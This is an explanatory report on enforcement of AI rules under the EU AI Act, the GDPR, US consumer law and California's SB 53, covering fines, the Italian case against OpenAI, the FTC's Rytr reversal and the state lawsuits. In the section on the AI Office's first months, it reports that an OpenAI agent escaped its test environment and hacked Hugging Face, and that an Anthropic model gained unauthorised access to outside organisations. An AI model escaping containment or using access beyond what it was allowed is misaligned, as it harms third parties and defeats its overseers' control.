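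The EU AI Act is a standalone act, but most of its enforcers already existed. In the text as legislators amended it in July (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), financial supervisors enforce the Act for banks' financial services, and product regulators enforce it for AI in products such as toys and medical devices. Data protection authorities, or bodies with similar independence, enforce it for high-risk AI used in policing, border control, courts and elections.

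The main new enforcer is the AI Office, a department of the European Commission. It supervises the developers of general-purpose models. With some exceptions, the July amendments also put it in sole charge of systems that a company builds on its own model and of AI in very large online platforms.

National authorities can demand a high-risk system's documentation and training data. They can see its source code only if they need it to judge compliance and other checks have not been enough. If a system breaks the rules, they can make the company correct it or take it off the market.

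#### What a large company could pay

Suppose a company has worldwide revenue of €10 billion. The percentage then exceeds the fixed sum in every tier.

| Breach | Limit | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR: duties such as security and impact assessments | €10 million or 2% | €200 million |
| GDPR: basic principles and people's rights | €20 million or 4% | €400 million |
| AI Act: banned practices | €35 million or 7% | €700 million |
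| AI Act: most other duties | €15 million or 3% | €300 million |
| AI Act: misleading information given to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | €100 million |
| AI Act: duties for general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% | €300 million |

The AI Act's top fine is larger than the GDPR's, but it applies only to banned practices. A bank could be fined up to €400 million under the GDPR for using applicants' data unlawfully, but only up to €300 million under the AI Act for failing to supervise its credit-scoring software. If a regulator had already fined the bank under the GDPR for the same conduct, the authority enforcing the AI Act would have to take that fine into account.

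For small firms, the GDPR has the higher limit. Under most of the AI Act, a small firm's maximum fine is the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of revenue, so a start-up with €2 million in revenue could pay at most €140,000, even for a banned practice. Its limit under the GDPR would still be €20 million, although regulators must keep fines proportionate. The AI Act's separate article on general-purpose models lacks this rule for small firms, so a start-up that trained such a model could in theory be fined up to €15 million.

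For systems that it alone supervises, the AI Office can also impose daily penalties on a company that refuses an inspection or ignores an order. The limit is 5% of average daily income or turnover, which is about €1.4 million a day for the company in the example.

Colorado's consumer code counts a separate violation for each consumer or transaction, so a lender that failed to notify 1,000 applicants could owe up to $20 million. SB 53's penalties are much lighter for large companies. A developer with $10 billion in revenue would owe at most $1 million per violation, or 0.01% of that revenue.

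#### When the regulator does nothing

Private lawsuits matter most when a regulator is short of staff or unwilling to act. The GDPR lets people complain to an authority, take that authority to court, sue the company and claim compensation.

Under the AI Act, anyone can complain to a national authority, which must take the complaint into account in its work. The act does not create a right to compensation, but consumer organisations can bring collective actions over breaches of it.

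A regulator may handle some breaches better than a court. If a developer keeps poor records of its safety tests, for example, there may be no loss to sue over. Businesses also argue that private lawsuits encourage weak claims that companies settle to avoid legal costs. But if only the attorney general can enforce a law, as in Colorado, its effect depends heavily on one official's priorities and budget.

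### Privacy law: Italy and OpenAI

Four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. Ten days earlier, on 20 March 2023, a fault had let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding age checks, clearer privacy information and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training.

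The fine came much later, on 2 November 2024, when the Garante ordered OpenAI to pay €15 million. It announced the decision that December. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) reports that the Garante found OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, and had not told users enough about how it used their data. The Garante also ordered the company to run a six-month publicity campaign across Italian radio, television, newspapers and websites, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*.

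On 18 March 2026 a Rome court annulled OpenAI's €15 million fine and the order for a publicity campaign, according to Wilson Sonsini's *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026), a law firm's notice about its client's victory. The court's full reasoning became available in May. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) says that the ruling depended almost entirely on one procedural point and has consequences for other cross-border cases.

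That point was probably which country's authority could decide the case. The GDPR normally gives a company a single lead authority, in the country of its main EU office. OpenAI had no EU office in March 2023, so the Garante could act on its own. By the time of the fine, OpenAI had set up in Ireland.

The annulment therefore does not show that OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. A Cross-Border Data Forum commentary (2026) questioned the size of the fine but considered the underlying findings hard to dispute. It noted that ChatGPT launched in Europe without age verification or an adequate legal basis for using personal data.

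The Garante got OpenAI to change ChatGPT within weeks, but three years later no fine was in force in the case. It had more success against Luka, the US developer of the companion chatbot Replika. It blocked Replika's use of Italians' data in February 2023 and fined Luka €5 million in 2025.

### Consumer law: the FTC and the states

The FTC applied consumer law to AI before most legislatures had passed any AI rules. In December 2023, it announced a settlement that banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. The FTC said the system had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters, more often in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. The case shows that a general ban on unfair practices can apply to biased software as well as false advertising.

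In September 2024 the FTC announced actions against five companies under the name Operation AI Comply. Three of the cases concerned deceptive business opportunities, according to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*. A fourth was against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". Most of these cases needed no new legal theory, because a false promise about what a product can do is deceptive whether or not the product uses AI.

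#### The Rytr reversal

The fifth case, against Rytr, was harder. The company sold an AI writing assistant that could produce a detailed product review from very little information. The FTC said Rytr had given its customers a tool likely to produce fake reviews, but did not accuse it of publishing any. Rytr accepted an order banning it from offering such a service, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025).

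The commissioners had approved the case by three votes to two. Andrew Ferguson, who had voted against it, became chairman in January 2025. That December, he and Mark Meador set the order aside. They were then the only members of the five-seat commission (Broadband Breakfast, *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr*, 2025).

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* (2025) set aside the commission's final Rytr order, citing the instruction in President Trump's AI Action Plan to review past FTC orders for undue burdens on AI innovation. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, this was the commission's first action under the plan. The commissioners also concluded that the original complaint had not described a violation of the law and that the Rytr order did not benefit consumers.

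There is a reasonable case for the reversal, since a writing assistant can have honest uses and its maker does not control what customers publish. But a tool that invents details about a product the user has not described has few honest uses as a review writer. The commission's membership and the president's policy changed between the two decisions, while the FTC Act stayed the same.

Under Trump, the FTC dropped its order against Rytr, which was based on what users might do with the company's product, but kept pursuing false claims about AI. In April 2025 it announced a settlement with Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said the detector was 53% accurate on general text in tests.

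#### Texas and the hospital software

States can enforce their own consumer laws whatever the FTC decides. In September 2024, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' records for hospital staff. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" (how often the software made up something serious) of less than one in 100,000. Paxton's office concluded that the figure was probably inaccurate.

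Pieces denied breaking the law and paid no penalty. For five years, it must explain how it calculates any accuracy figure it advertises, and it must also warn customers about harmful uses of its products. The settlement shows that an attorney general can get useful information from an AI developer without an AI statute. But Paxton had a case mainly because Pieces had published a precise number. A company that sold equally unreliable software without making claims about its accuracy would have been harder to pursue for deception.

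#### Nine states against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general sued it on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026), their main allegation is that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

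The nine suits will test consumer law much more than the Pieces settlement did. The states have not yet proved their claims, and to do so they will have to connect OpenAI's safety statements with the behaviour of a chatbot that gives different answers to different people. More than a dozen private lawsuits over alleged harms are also under way, so victims do not have to rely on an attorney general.

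### Standalone acts: a short record

#### Europe's missing authorities

EU member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities under the AI Act. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) noted that in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 states. In June the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the act, counted nine states that had named both kinds of authority the act requires. Twelve had partly met this requirement, and six had named no authority.

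The law firm CMS gives a very different account in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, which says that member states complied with the duty to notify the Commission of their authorities. The counts probably measure different things. Product regulators already existed, and the act gives them responsibility for AI in the products they check. A country could therefore have dozens of authorities on paper before passing the law that appoints its main AI regulator. CMS also raises the risk that having so many authorities, about 74 per country on average, could make enforcement inconsistent.

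The missing appointments have done limited damage so far because most high-risk duties have not started. They would matter more for the act's bans, which already apply.

#### The AI Office's first four months

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

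The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They went to more than 30 developers, according to GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Developers of the most powerful models also received questions about their additional duties.

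Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, observed that the AI Office had been very cooperative before August but now expected companies to have their documents ready. He reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser.

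Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a developer if it finds that the developer intentionally or negligently ignored a request or gave misleading answers. The Commission must first share its preliminary findings and let the company respond. The EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The first serious test of enforcement concerns two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

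On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Under the act, the Commission can "request" a recall, but a developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its revenue.

It is uncertain whether the act covers the two incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) discusses models that escape during testing and cites lawyers who said the exemption for research puts testing outside the act. The Commission can still ask how the companies secure and monitor the models they already sell in Europe. Punishing either company for the escape itself would be harder, because the Commission would have to show that the exemption did not apply.

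By early December the AI Office had apparently not fined anyone or ordered a recall.

#### California's SB 53

California's attorney general has apparently not yet brought a public case under SB 53. The law's effects are hard for outsiders to see because the state does not have to publish its first anonymized summary of developers' incident reports until 2027.

The lack of lawsuits could mean that developers are complying, that officials are resolving problems privately, or that nobody is checking closely. The published safety frameworks should eventually help show which is true, because outsiders can compare a developer's conduct with its promises.

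### Are existing enforcers faster?

Supporters of using existing law to regulate AI argue that its enforcers already have staff, powers and experience. In its 2025 AI plan, Australia's government cited regulators' expertise as a reason to rely on established laws. Canada's proposed chatbot duties, by contrast, need a commission that does not exist yet.

The Italian case supports this argument. The Garante acted on ChatGPT four months after its release, while the AI Office could not use its enforcement powers until three years and eight months after the release. But the office sent its first requests 22 days after those powers took effect. Most of the delay came from passing the act and giving companies time to prepare. The GDPR also took years to pass, and companies then had two years to prepare.

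Existing enforcers have been less successful at finishing cases. A court annulled Italy's fine, Texas's settlement included no penalty, and the FTC withdrew its order against Rytr. The nine state lawsuits against OpenAI began more than three years after ChatGPT's release. Preparing a case well takes time, and some of the harms alleged in those suits became clear only after millions of people had used the chatbot.

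#### Outside their remit

Acting quickly helps little if a regulator has no power over the problem. When a model breaks out of a laboratory's test and enters another company's computers, a data protection authority can investigate if personal data were at risk. The FTC could act if the developer had misled its customers about security. Neither has a general power to require safer testing. Prosecutors can use computer-crime laws, but many require intent, which may be hard to prove when no employee planned the intrusion.

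The AI Act is a standalone law, but its research exemption leaves a similar gap. Legislators could narrow that exemption without changing the act's purpose, whereas a duty to contain dangerous models would fit badly in the GDPR.

Standalone acts can also make older laws easier to enforce. If a developer publishes a safety framework because SB 53 requires it, and then doesn't follow that framework, it may also have misled its customers. An attorney general would then have a written promise to compare with the company's conduct, as Paxton had with Pieces.

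#### Staff and expertise

An existing regulator may not have the staff or money to regulate AI. New York City's consumer department missed many possible violations of the hiring law, and Colorado's legislators paid for only part of one lawyer's time to write the state's AI rules.

The AI Office can bring in independent experts to evaluate a model, and for systems that it alone supervises, it can recover the cost of an investigation from a company that broke the rules. National authorities have no comparable access to general-purpose models. If a national authority cannot finish examining a hiring tool because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply the information it considers relevant within 30 days.

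A specialist office can still be slow or timid. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which also wants to help European AI companies compete, and the office's independence from politics is no more certain than the FTC's.

#### Too little time to judge

The AI Office had held its main powers for only four months by early December. France's data protection authority fined Google €50 million, the first very large fine under the GDPR, eight months after that law took effect. The lack of an AI Act fine so far is therefore weak evidence that the new system is slower.

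SB 53 has been in effect for 11 months, and Colorado's act and California's duties on automated decisions have not yet taken effect. Existing regulators have a longer enforcement record so far mainly because for years nobody else could act.
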